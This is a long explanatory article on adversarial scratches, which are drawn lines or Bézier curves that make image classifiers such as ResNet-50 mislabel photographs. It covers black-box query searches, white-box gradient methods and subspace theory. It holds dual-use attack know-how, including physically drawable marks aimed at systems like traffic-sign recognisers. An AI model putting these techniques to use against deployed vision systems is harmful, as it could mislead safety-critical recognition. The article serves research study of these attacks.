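# Adversarial scratches: attacking image classifiers with a few drawn lines and curves

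## What an adversarial scratch is and where the idea came from

An adversarial scratch is a thin line or curve that someone draws over an image to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023), a computer designed a single black curve for a photograph of a leopard, and a person copied it by hand onto the leopard's body. ResNet-50, a widely used network that Nara and Matsui had trained to sort pictures into 101 classes, then labelled the photograph "mayfly", although a person can still see that it shows a leopard. Drawing one curve on the leopard's body had the same effect on other leopard photographs.

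The leopard was selected from the successful attacks. Adding one computer-designed curve changed the label of 64 out of 400 photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Nara and Matsui also had access to the network's internal workings while they designed the curves. Most research on scratches concerns an attacker who can only submit images to the classifier and see its output. Scratches appeal to such an attacker because a few numbers fully specify where a scratch starts, how it bends, where it ends and what colour it is. Searching over those numbers ought to be easier than searching over the colours of thousands of separate pixels.

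### Adversarial examples, access and queries

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue components. Classifiers usually take these numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns an image x into a list of scores, one for each class, and its prediction C(x) is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, an adversarial example is an altered image x′ that stays close to x by some agreed measure, while C(x) = y and C(x′) ≠ y. The condition C(x) = y excludes errors that the classifier makes without an attack. Researchers therefore discard the images that the classifier already gets wrong, and an attack's success rate is the share of the remaining images that it causes the classifier to misclassify.

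The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks in its standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)). In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model but not the training data. NIST sorts these attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel would lower the score of the correct class. Nara and Matsui designed their curves this way.

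In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and each image submitted counts as one query. Some services return scores, and others return only the winning label. If a trial curve lowers the leopard's score from 0.9 to 0.6 but the label is still "leopard", an attacker who sees scores knows the curve helped and can try a variation of it, while one who sees only labels can't tell that anything changed. The black-box scratch attacks of 2019 to 2023 mostly relied on scores.

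The effort an attack takes is measured mainly in queries. *STROKE* (2026), the most recent black-box attack in this line of work, notes that each query takes the attacker waiting time and money and uses up part of any quota the service sets. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Experimenters normally set a query limit and count an attack as failed if it reaches that limit, so a success rate means little unless the limit is also reported.

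Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. Untargeted attacks are easier, especially when many of the classes are similar. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most scratch experiments, has 1,000 classes, and many are similar, such as related breeds of dog. Nara and Matsui avoided ImageNet because an untargeted attack could succeed too easily on it. High untargeted success rates on ImageNet are therefore somewhat less impressive than they seem.

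### How large is a scratch?

"Close to x" needs a measure, and the choice of measure decides what kind of change an attacker will look for. Three measures are common, all of them applied to the difference between the altered image and the original:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single number.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
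- L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all, however much each one changed. In the scratch literature a pixel counts once, even if all three of its colour components change.

Take a plain mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with every number equal to 0.5, and alter it in two ways.

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every number by 0.01 | 50,176 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Draw black scratches covering 400 pixels | 400 | 17.3 | 0.5 |

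The scratches are fifty times larger than the other change when measured by L∞, but less than a hundredth of its size when measured by L0, which counts changed pixels, because they touch only 0.8% of the pixels. An attacker with a small L∞ or L2 limit will usually spread the change thinly over nearly the whole image, where people do not notice it. An L0 limit does not restrict how much each pixel changes, so an attacker working under one will typically push a few pixels to extreme colours.

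A scratch is an L0 attack in which the changed pixels must also lie along a line or curve. The extra rule is needed because L0 counts changed pixels regardless of where they are. *Adversarial Scratches* (Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of change with practically the same pixel limit: 400 pixels anywhere in the image, a solid square patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and three curves of at most 133 pixels each. L0 alone does not distinguish them, but a person looking at the image would see scattered dots, a sticker or some scrawl.

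None of these measures guarantees that the image's original label is still correct. Calling a scratched picture of a leopard an adversarial example assumes that it still shows a leopard. One thin line hardly puts that in doubt, but more or longer strokes can. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some of their doodles destroy the meaning of the image, and it is then unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake.

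### From single pixels to curves

In much of the early work on adversarial examples, researchers looked for changes too faint for people to see. Scratches grew out of work that allowed visible changes but limited the area they covered.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the L0 budget to its minimum of one pixel. They described an altered pixel by five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour, and chose them with an evolutionary search that used only the classifier's scores. Such a search keeps a population of candidate solutions, generates variations on them and retains the better ones. In their geometrical picture, an attack that can change every pixel slightly explores a small region all around the original image, while an attack on a few pixels explores a thin slice through the space of images but can move any distance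 along it. The five-number description is less practical for larger marks because each extra pixel adds five numbers, so an attack that can alter any 400 pixels requires choosing 2,000 numbers.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, a name short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", worked with a larger area and with full access to the network. They confined plainly visible noise to a small square, about 2% of the image, away from the main object. The device that confines it is a mask m, a grid of zeros and ones of the same size as the image. With δ for the noise, the altered image is

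x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the grids entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the noise replaces it. A scratch fits the same formula, with the ones arranged along a curve instead of filling a square.

Karmon and colleagues also distinguished two domains for attacks, and the difference matters for every later result. In the image domain, altered pixels must stay in the legal range from 0 to 1, so the result can be saved as an ordinary image file. In the network domain, the attacker may feed the network values outside that range.

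In December 2019, Jere, Koushanfar and colleagues combined the visible, confined noise of LaVAN with a search that needs no gradients in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*. The situations they had in mind included a scratch on a camera sensor and a laser beam pointed at a vehicle's camera. They placed a straight line at a random, fixed position on the image, then used an evolutionary search to adjust the colour of every pixel on the line until the classifier output a class chosen in advance. Colours could leave the legal range, so this was a network-domain attack, and Jere and colleagues listed the very large pixel changes it needed among its limitations.

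This first kind of scratch required searching over 3m numbers for a line covering m pixels, or 1,200 for a line of 400 pixels. The 2020 revision of the preprint added curved scratches and scratches of a single colour. When the whole scratch shares one colour, the list of numbers no longer grows with its length.

Giulivi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, built their method around describing each scratch with a short list of numbers. Each scratch is a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by three control points. Six numbers place the points and three set the colour, so nine numbers describe the curve however many pixels it covers. The attacker may use only eight colours, all of them valid pixel values at the extremes of the range, such as pure red, black or white. In the 2019 version, Jere and colleagues had fixed the line in place and searched over its colours,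 whereas the later attack moves and bends the line and allows little choice of colour.

The purpose also changed, because Giulivi and colleagues wanted marks that someone could put on a real object. They argued that such a mark has to stay on that one object and form a small connected region. Scattered pixels do not form a connected region. A patch meets both conditions but requires a printed sticker, while a scratch would in principle need only a marker or a spray can. *Adversarial scratches* (2023) came out as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in January 2023. Nara and Matsui's doodles followed in November 2023. *STROKE*, from October 2026, builds its marks out of angled rectangles, which can look like scratches, but the attack does not require that anyone could draw them on a real object.

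Most of the direct evidence on adversarial scratches comes from 2019 to 2023 and from networks designed in 2014 and 2015, such as ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and VGG-19. It shows how scratches worked against those classifiers but doesn't establish how far those results apply to newer models.

### What the evidence has to settle

The case for scratches depends mainly on whether a short parameter vector, the list of numbers that describes the scratch, saves queries. Testing this requires comparisons that hold everything else fixed. Against ResNet-50, the median successful attack took 32,480 queries in the 2019 experiments of Jere and colleagues and 27 in those of Giulivi and colleagues, but almost everything else changed between the two. The earlier attack was targeted and used a randomly placed line. The later one was untargeted, could put its three curves anywhere, and used a different search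 algorithm.

Every scratch is a set of changed pixels, so an attack that can change any pixels, with the same budget and colours, could in principle make the same change, along with a vast number of others that no curve can produce. Given unlimited queries, a scratch attack can therefore never do better than an any-pixel attack, and on some images it will fail where scattered pixels would have worked. Its only possible advantage is finding a successful change with fewer queries.

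A saturated red curve across a traffic sign is visible to anyone who looks, but a person may take it for graffiti, and in many systems no person looks at all. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) treat stealth towards human inspection and automatic detection as separate properties, and find that leading black-box attacks tend to favour one property at the expense of others. Scratches should also be assessed separately on each, because a filter may easily erase a mark that a passer-by would ignore, and the run of near-identical queries that produced the mark may stand out in the service's logs.

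## How a scratch is encoded, drawn and searched for

A scratch attack needs a rule for turning a short list of numbers into a mark on the image, and a method for finding numbers whose mark makes the classifier misclassify the image. Giulivi and colleagues call these the perturbation model and the search strategy. Each can largely be changed without changing the other. Giulivi and colleagues tried four search methods on the same curves, and Jere and colleagues used one search method for both lines and curves.

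The mark enters the image through the same mask equation that Karmon and colleagues used for their square of noise:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

As before, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m is now 1 along the scratch and 0 elsewhere in all three colour channels, and δ holds the scratch's colours instead of noise. A scratch therefore replaces the pixels it covers rather than tinting them.

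In the LaVAN attack, the search chose the colours in δ. With a parametric scratch, one short vector determines both grids, m and δ. Some of its numbers determine which entries of m are one, and the others set the single colour that fills δ.

### The curve and its parameter vector

Call the three control points of a quadratic Bézier curve P₀, P₁ and P₂, each a pair of pixel coordinates. As t runs from 0 to 1, the formula

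B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)tP₁ + t²P₂

gives successive points along the curve. The course notes *Bézier Curves* explain such formulas as a centre of mass. Imagine a weight at each control point. At t = 0 all the weight is at P₀; as t grows it shifts towards P₁ and then P₂, and the balance point of the three traces the curve.

Take P₀ = (20, 100), P₁ = (110, 20) and P₂ = (200, 100). At t = 0.5 the three weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so

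x = 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 110 + 0.25 × 200 = 110,
y = 0.25 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 60.

The curve starts at P₀, bends towards P₁ but passes 40 pixels short of it, and ends at P₂. Because the weights are never negative and always add up to 1, the curve stays inside the triangle formed by the control points, so an attacker who keeps all three points inside the image keeps the whole scratch inside it.

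Jere and colleagues used a slightly more general curve in 2020, the rational Bézier curve, which has an extra number W for the pull of the middle point:

B(t) = [(1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)tW P₁ + t²P₂] / [(1 − t)² + 2(1 − t)tW + t²].

When W = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary one, because the denominator (1 − t)² + 2(1 − t)t + t² equals ((1 − t) + t)², which is 1 for every t. Jere and colleagues let W range from 0 to 7. With the control points above, the point at t = 0.5 is (110, 100) when W = 0, since the middle control point has no effect and the scratch is a straight line. It is (110, 60) when W = 1 and (110, 30) when W = 7. The ordinary quadratic curve is always part of a parabola, but the weighted one can also follow an exact circular arc. Giulivi and colleagues dropped the weight in 2022, probably with little loss, because moving P₁ also changes how sharply the curve bends.

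The resulting parameter vectors are short:

| Scratch | Position and shape | Colour | Numbers per scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, Jere and colleagues | 4 (two endpoints) | 3, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 7 |
| Curve, Jere and colleagues | 6 (three points) and W | 3, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Curve, Giulivi and colleagues | 6 (three points) | 3, each either 0 or 1 | 9 |
| Doodle, Nara and Matsui | 8 (four points) | none, always black | 8 |

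The colour ranges are for the image domain. For n scratches, the attacker joins n such lists end to end, so three of the curves from 2022 take 27 numbers. Those curves can have only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colours because each colour component must be 0 or 1.

A short vector still allows a vast number of scratches. If each of a curve's three control points can sit on any of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and the curve can be any one of eight colours, there are 50,176³ × 8 possible vectors, or about 10¹⁵. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the choice of which to try matters a great deal.

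To draw the curve, the program evaluates B(t) at closely spaced values of t and sets the pixel under each point to the scratch's colour. The 2022 curves are one pixel wide. Where scratches cross, later ones overwrite earlier ones.

### Cutting a curve to a pixel budget and a target region

The parameter vector does not limit how many pixels the curve covers or keep it on one object, such as a traffic sign, so Giulivi and colleagues trim the curve to fit these limits. For example, a straight diagonal across a 224 by 224 image takes 224 pixels, but their main experiment allowed only 133 per scratch. The attacker could instead reject every curve that breaks a limit, but that might waste most of the search.

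The paper's code follows the curve from t = 0 and keeps pixels from the first one inside the target region until the curve leaves the region or the budget runs out. It discards the rest, including any later stretch where the curve re-enters the region, even if that stretch is longer than the one it kept.

The piece that remains is itself a quadratic Bézier curve. If it runs from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75, for example, substituting t = 0.25 + 0.5u gives a formula that traces it as u runs from 0 to 1. The original formula is quadratic in t, so the new one is quadratic in u, and three control points can describe any such curve. The trimmed scratch therefore needs no more numbers than the original.

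To find the new control points, the program uses a subdivision procedure that goes back to Paul de Casteljau, who devised it at the car maker Citroën in 1959. Cutting the example curve at t = 0.25 takes two steps:

1. Go a quarter of the way from P₀ to P₁, which gives (42.5, 80), and a quarter of the way from P₁ to P₂, which gives (132.5, 40).
2. Go a quarter of the way from the first of these points to the second. The result, (65, 70), lies on the curve.

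The part after the cut has the control points (65, 70), (132.5, 40) and (200, 100). A second cut, at the old t = 0.75, removes the unwanted end. The shortened curve covers the old values of t from 0.25 to 1, so the old t = 0.75 becomes (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 2/3. Cutting there leaves (65, 70), (110, 50) and (155, 70). The midpoint of this new curve is (110, 60), the same point as before.

Giulivi and colleagues' pseudocode omits the rescaling to 2/3 and uses 0.75 for the second cut. In this example, that would put the middle control point at about (115.6, 47.5) and shift the middle of the scratch by about three pixels. The error is small, but following the printed steps exactly does not reproduce the piece they are supposed to keep.

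### The search loop

The black-box search repeats a short cycle, which programmers call an ask-and-tell loop:

1. Ask the search method for a parameter vector.
2. Trim the curve if necessary and draw it on the original image.
3. Submit the altered image to the classifier as one query and read the scores.
4. Turn the scores into a single number, the loss, which is lower for a more promising scratch.
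5. Stop if the classifier's answer is wrong. Otherwise, tell the search method the loss and start again.

Every cycle begins from the clean image, so scratches from failed attempts don't pile up. Giulivi and colleagues gave up on an image after 10,000 cycles.

The search method records the loss of the trimmed scratch against the vector it originally proposed. This makes no difference for a curve that is already within the limits, but trimming can make other vectors indistinguishable. For example, any curve that misses the target region altogether changes no pixels, so its loss is the same as the untouched photograph's and provides no information about which way to move the curve.

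The loss in step 4 decides what counts as progress. Giulivi and colleagues used the margin loss,

L = f(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} f(x′)_i,

where f(x′)_i is the classifier's score for class i and y is the correct class. It measures the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Suppose one scratch leaves "leopard" at 0.45 with no other class above 0.10, and another leaves "leopard" at 0.50 with "jaguar" at 0.48. The first scratch reduces the leopard's score more, but its margin is 0.35 and the second one's is only 0.02. The margin loss therefore favours the second, which needs just a slight further change to flip the label. Once the loss drops below zero, a wrong class has the highest score and the attack has succeeded.

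Jere and colleagues had used different objectives in 2020. For a targeted attack, with s the original class and t now standing for the target class, theirs was

F = α log f(x′)_t − β log f(x′)_s,

which the attacker tries to make as large as possible. A grid search, meaning a trial of many combinations, led them to α = 1 and β = 50. With natural logarithms, doubling the target's score then adds 0.7 to F, whereas halving the original class's score adds 34.7. The objective is thus mainly about driving the original class down, with a slight preference for the chosen replacement. Their text maximises F, but their pseudocode keeps the candidate with the lower value, so a working program has to reverse the sign somewhere.

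Their untargeted attack maximised the entropy of the scores, −Σ f(x′)_i log f(x′)_i, which is highest when the classifier gives every class the same score. This is less direct than using the margin. With only two classes, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, an even split has 0.69, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have 0.33 again. Maximising entropy therefore pushes the classifier towards equal scores, where the label may flip, but does not reward a confident mistake. The program also has to check the label separately, because no particular entropy value shows that it has changed.

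### Differential evolution, CMA-ES and NGO

Jere and colleagues searched for image-domain scratches with differential evolution. It starts from a population of random parameter vectors and builds a challenger for each member. To do so, it picks three vectors a, b and c from the population at random and computes a mutant, a + 0.8 × (b − c), one number at a time. If the first number, the horizontal position of P₀, is 100 in a, 140 in b and 90 in c, the mutant gets

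100 + 0.8 × (140 − 90) = 140.

If a had held 200, the result would have been 240, which is outside a 224-pixel image, and the program would have moved it back to the boundary. Jere and colleagues chose the method for attacks that must stay within the legal pixel range because it handles such limits easily.

The challenger then takes each of its numbers from the mutant with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the existing member, so a ten-number curve gets about seven numbers from the mutant. The program draws the challenger and queries the classifier, and the challenger replaces the existing member if it scores at least as well.

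The differences between members set the size of the steps. Early on, the population is scattered over the image and b − c is often large, so the scratches move a long way. As better vectors replace worse ones and the members come to resemble each other, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Each round uses one query per member. For CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, Jere and colleagues used 50 members for 50 rounds, or 2,500 queries. Their basic setting for ImageNet was 100 members for 100 rounds, or 10,000 queries.

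For the fixed lines with thousands of colour values, they turned to CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It doesn't carry a population over from one round to the next. It maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over parameter vectors, draws a fresh batch from it each round, and adjusts the distribution according to which candidates did best. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out, each candidate is

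μ + σ × (a random draw from N(0, C)),

where N(0, C) is a normal distribution centred on zero. (Hansen writes m for the mean μ, a letter already taken here by the mask.) Three things adapt:

- The mean μ moves to a weighted average of the best candidates in the batch, with the largest weight on the best one.
- The covariance matrix C changes the directions in which the search spreads out. If good scratches tend to have both P₀ and P₂ further to the right, C comes to link those two numbers, and later batches contain more scratches that shift sideways as a whole.
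- The step size σ grows when the mean keeps moving in a consistent direction and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

The matrix is the distinctive part. In the compact form that *EvoGrad* (2025) gives for its update,

C_new = (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂Σwᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

The first term retains most of the old matrix. In the second term, p accumulates the mean's recent moves, which stretches the distribution along the direction the search has been moving. In the third, yᵢ is Hansen's notation for the step from the mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and the weights wᵢ favour the better candidates. The constants c₁ and c₂ control how quickly new information replaces old.

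CMA-ES has to estimate a covariance matrix from the candidates it has tried. This matrix has 45 distinct entries for a search over nine numbers, but 720,600 for a search over the 1,200 colour values of a 400-pixel line. Jere and colleagues still preferred CMA-ES for the larger problem because the colours in that attack were unbounded, as is the normal distribution from which CMA-ES draws its candidates. On ImageNet, they ran it with 40 candidates per round for up to 400 rounds.

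Giulivi and colleagues got their best results with a third option, NGO, from Nevergrad, an open-source library of gradient-free search methods. Meta AI's *Nevergrad an evolutionary optimization platform adds new key features* presents NGO alongside the library's "competence map" optimisers, which choose an algorithm based on the number of evaluations available, the number and type of parameters, and how many evaluations can run in parallel. Giulivi and colleagues expand the name as "neuro-genetic optimization", which suggests a single evolutionary algorithm instead.

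*Black-Box Optimization Revisited* (2020) lists the selection rules for NGOpt8, a later version of NGO. When there are more than seven parameters, all continuous, and the budget exceeds 6,000 sequential evaluations, NGOpt8 uses half the budget for CMA-ES and half for Powell's method, which improves a solution along one direction at a time. A scratch search with nine or 27 parameters and 10,000 queries fits this rule if the program treats the colours as continuous. Most of the successful 2022 attacks would then have ended during the CMA-ES half. Whether they did depends on which version of NGO ran, so it is hard to attribute the 2022 results to any one algorithm.

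### Using gradients to move the control points

All of these methods learn about the classifier by trial and error. A white-box attacker can calculate how the loss would change if each control point moved slightly, and then move every point in the direction that helps. The calculation is an application of the chain rule, which *A Tour of Differentiable Rasterization* writes out for drawings in general. With v for the parameter vector,

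dL/dv = dL/dx′ × dx′/dv.

The first factor is how the loss changes with each pixel, and any white-box attack computes it. The second is how each pixel changes with the control points. Rasterisation, the step that turns a curve into pixels, normally colours a pixel either completely or not at all, so moving a control point by a hundredth of a pixel usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a whole pixel on or off. Mihai and Hare (2021) point out in *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching* that the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for deciding where to move the curve.

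Drawing the line with a soft edge allows the search to use gradients. Each pixel gets the value exp(−d²/s²), where d is its distance from the nearest point of the curve and s controls the line's thickness. If s = 1, a pixel at a distance of one has the value 0.37. If the curve moves a tenth of a pixel closer, the value rises to 0.44. Because small movements of the curve produce small changes in the image, the gradient can be used to find movements that lower the loss. The lines are slightly blurred, but the program can switch to ordinary drawing after the search.

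In *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning*, Li, Lukáč and colleagues start from anti-aliasing, which graphics software uses to smooth jagged edges. Anti-aliasing makes each pixel's colour an average over a small area, and that average changes continuously as an edge moves through the area. Only pixels near the edge contribute to the gradient in this method, whereas nearly every pixel can in Mihai and Hare's, which takes considerably more memory. Li and colleagues also advise against approximating a curve with short straight segments, because a slight change in a control point can alter the number of segments and change the image abruptly. Mihai and Hare acknowledge this risk but had no problems using such an approximation.

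Nara and Matsui used the rasteriser of Li and colleagues for their black doodles. Since black is zero in every colour component, δ drops out of the mask equation, leaving x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x. They used Adam, a standard gradient-descent method, to adjust the control points and lower the logarithm of the correct class's score. For each update they summed the loss over ten randomly displaced or distorted copies of the curve, so that the doodle would still work if a person copied it imprecisely. They began to penalise the doodle's area only after it had fooled the classifier under ten further random distortions. When they tried to shrink the curve and fool the classifier at the same time, the attack often failed.

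Gradients are good at adjusting an existing line, but they don't show where a new line would be most useful. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore combined gradients with random trials in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*. Their marks are straight black lines, each defined by the four coordinates of its endpoints and drawn with Mihai and Hare's soft rasteriser. Every 100 steps, the program adds ten random lines and measures how strongly the loss responds to the coordinates of each line, old and new. It keeps the lines with the strongest response, increasing the total by one each round until it reaches the maximum. Between rounds, gradient descent moves the endpoints.

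To allow for an unsteady hand, Khachaturov and colleagues also shifted the endpoints at random during the search and erased a quarter of the drawn pixels. If 1,000 steps passed without improvement, the program went back to the best lines so far and tried again, up to four times. For a white-box attacker, all this takes computing time rather than queries. The time can be substantial, and Khachaturov and colleagues cited it as one reason for testing only 500 images.

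## Theory: why fewer parameters can lower the cost, and what they give up

The usual argument for a short parameter vector comes from attacks that estimate gradients with queries. A black-box attacker can approximate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the score. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, worked through the image one number at a time. With f for the loss, h for a small amount and eᵢ for a step in the i-th number alone, the fraction

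[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

approximates the i-th component of the gradient at a cost of two queries. For the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 image, one full gradient costs 301,056 queries, and the attacker needs a new one after every step. The same procedure on the 27 numbers that describe three scratches would cost 54.

In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) instead tested one random direction at a time. They drew a random unit vector u and compared f(x + βu) with f(x), where β is small. This takes two queries regardless of image size, but the result is less informative in a larger space because the typical cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The cosine is 0.19 for d = 27 but 0.0026 for d = 150,528, where a random step is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

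Many poor steps can still add up to a good one, and optimisation theory limits how many are needed. For a convex loss, which is shaped like a single valley, the error remaining after T steps is at most a constant times √(d/T). The same rate holds for non-convex losses, but there it guarantees only that the search reaches a place where the loss is nearly flat. To keep this bound fixed, T has to grow in proportion to d. An attack on all 150,528 pixel values has about 5,575 times as many parameters as a scratch attack with 27, but this doesn't establish that the scratch attack needs 5,575 times fewer queries.

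### Where the bound stops applying

These results assume a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. That is a reasonable approximation when the attacker adjusts colours by small amounts. It fails for the position of a scratch, where tiny movements of a control point usually have no effect and larger ones change many pixels at once. If a curve one pixel wide shifts sideways by one pixel, nearly every pixel it covered returns to its original colour and about as many new ones take the scratch's colour. With only eight colours allowed, every change of colour is a jump too. As a function of the 27 numbers, the loss therefore has flat stretches, sudden jumps and many local minima. The bound also doesn't apply to the search methods that scratch attacks use, because they don't estimate gradients.

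Even if the loss were smooth, the bound would measure only how close the search gets to the best result in the space it explores, and a small space may contain no good ones.

Restricting an attack to a small subspace helps only if that subspace contains more of the gradient than a random one of the same size. Suppose an attacker measures the slope of the loss along 27 random, mutually perpendicular directions. Together these typically capture √(27/150,528), or 1.3%, of the gradient's length. Now suppose the attacker first chooses 27 random patterns and allows only changes that mix them in some proportion. Measuring the slope along 27 perpendicular directions inside this 27-dimensional subspace again typically captures 1.3%, because they are still 27 random directions. The restriction saves no queries and prevents the attacker from using the rest of the gradient.

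An experiment in *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) fits this reasoning. Yan and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, inside random subspaces of various sizes, and limited each attack to 2,000 queries. Above about 500 dimensions, adding more barely changed the failure rate or the query counts. With 2,000 dimensions the failure rate was close to 10%, about the same as in the full space. They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer effective dimensions than the image has numbers, but concluded that random subspaces improved on the existing attack only to a limited extent. An attacker could therefore discard about five-sixths of the dimensions without much harm, but doing so saved few queries.

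Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, argue for searching a small subspace when the attacker sees only labels. Their attack, qFool, starts from an image on the edge between two labels, adds many small random changes and records which ones flip the label. Averaging the results gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly across the edge, because the irrelevant parts of the random changes cancel out. They cancel better in a small subspace, where the same number of random changes covers fewer dimensions. The estimate is then more accurate within the subspace but misses the part of the gradient outside it, so Liu and colleagues recommend a "properly chosen" subspace. They used one that contained only smooth, low-frequency patterns.

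### The price of a restriction

An attacker who gives up most directions usually has to make a larger change. Consider a linear classifier, whose gradient w is the same everywhere, and suppose the correct class leads by M. The shortest change that removes the lead runs along the gradient and has length M/‖w‖. If the change must stay in a subspace S, the shortest one has length M/‖P_S w‖, where P_S w is the part of w that lies in S. A random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space retains about √(m/d) of w's length, so the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long.

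In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the same factor holds approximately, with high probability, for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries (the surfaces in image space where the label changes) are flat enough. They checked the formula on 1,000 images for each of several networks, with a new random subspace for each image. On VGG-19, when the subspace had a hundredth of the image's dimensions, the predicted factor was 10 and the measured average was 10.4.

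For m = 27 the factor is 75, but the changes it multiplies can be tiny. Suppose the smallest unrestricted change that fools a network has an L2 length of 0.2. Multiplying by 75 gives 15, which is still less than the 17.3 of the black scratches that covered 400 pixels of a plain grey image in the earlier example. Scratches change the pixels they touch so much that they can reach the required length even when the factor is this large.

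The formula may not hold for so few dimensions. Twenty-seven is 1/5,575 of 150,528, far below the smallest share in the VGG-19 test. The theorem also requires a flatter boundary for a smaller subspace, at least 56 times flatter for 27 dimensions than for a hundredth of the total. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries and found them flat enough for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions, though a slice can miss curvature in other directions.

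The theorem fits the scratches of 2019 better than those of 2022. In 2019 the line was fixed and only its colours varied, so the possible changes to a line of 400 pixels form a true subspace with 1,200 dimensions. If this subspace behaved like a random one, the attack would need changes about 11 times longer than those of an unrestricted attack, which may help to explain the very large pixel values that Jere and colleagues reported.

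Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. The smallest mixture of these words that changed the label changed it to "pineapple", and the altered image looked the same as the original. So patterns made of strokes can be enough to fool a classifier, at least when the attacker may blend hundreds of them at any strength, whereas a scratch attacker gets three curves, all at full strength.

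### Few strong pixels or many weak ones

L2 isn't the natural measure for a scratch, which pushes a limited number of pixels as far as they will go. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the analysis to other measures. They limited the change to a size ε in the Lp norm and confined it to a subspace V of the full image space X. For p greater than 1, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

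ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With L2, p and q are both 2, which gives the same square root that Fawzi and colleagues found. With L∞, q is 1 and the square root disappears, so an attacker who can change half as many numbers needs to change each twice as much.

In a linear classifier under an L∞ limit, the best attack moves every available number by ε in whichever direction works against the correct class. The total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the corresponding gradient components. For a random selection of numbers, that sum is proportional to how many are selected, so halving the selection and doubling ε leaves the total effect unchanged on average.

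Godfrey and colleagues' main experiment used a ResNet-50 that classified about 73% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They took 10,000 of these images at random and, for each one, drew a fresh random set of numbers that the attack could change. Each number was one colour component of one pixel. They then ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent, a white-box method that follows the gradient and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit. They repeated this for eight values of ε and eight subspace sizes. Plotted against ε alone, the success curves for different subspace sizes were far apart. Plotted against the combined quantity, they nearly coincided. Success fell sharply only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the numbers. (They counted all errors as successes, including those on images the network already got wrong, so their rates run higher than the success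 rates used elsewhere in the scratch literature.)

The L∞ formula gives a rough idea of how much force a scratch has. Three curves of 133 pixels cover at most 399 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%. If every colour component of those pixels moved by the full range of 1, the combined quantity would be

1 × 399/50,176 ≈ 0.008 ≈ 2/255.

So 399 pixels at full amplitude correspond to a change of about 2/255 on every pixel. Ordinary image files store colours in steps of 1/255, and most people wouldn't notice a change of two steps. White-box attacks of that size routinely defeat networks that have no special defences. By this estimate, the pixel budget in the scratch experiments was large enough to defeat such networks.

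The figure should be treated as an upper estimate, for two reasons. First, a mid-grey pixel can move by only 0.5 in either direction, which reduces the equivalent to 1/255 on a grey image. Second, the formula assumes that the attacker can push each colour component of each pixel in its own best direction, but a scratch has one colour along its whole length. If the best direction varied at random from pixel to pixel, most of the effects along the curve would cancel, and a curve of 133 pixels would have only about 1/√133, or a twelfth, of the effect it could have if each pixel's colour were chosen separately. The attacker can recover some of this loss by choosing where the curve goes.

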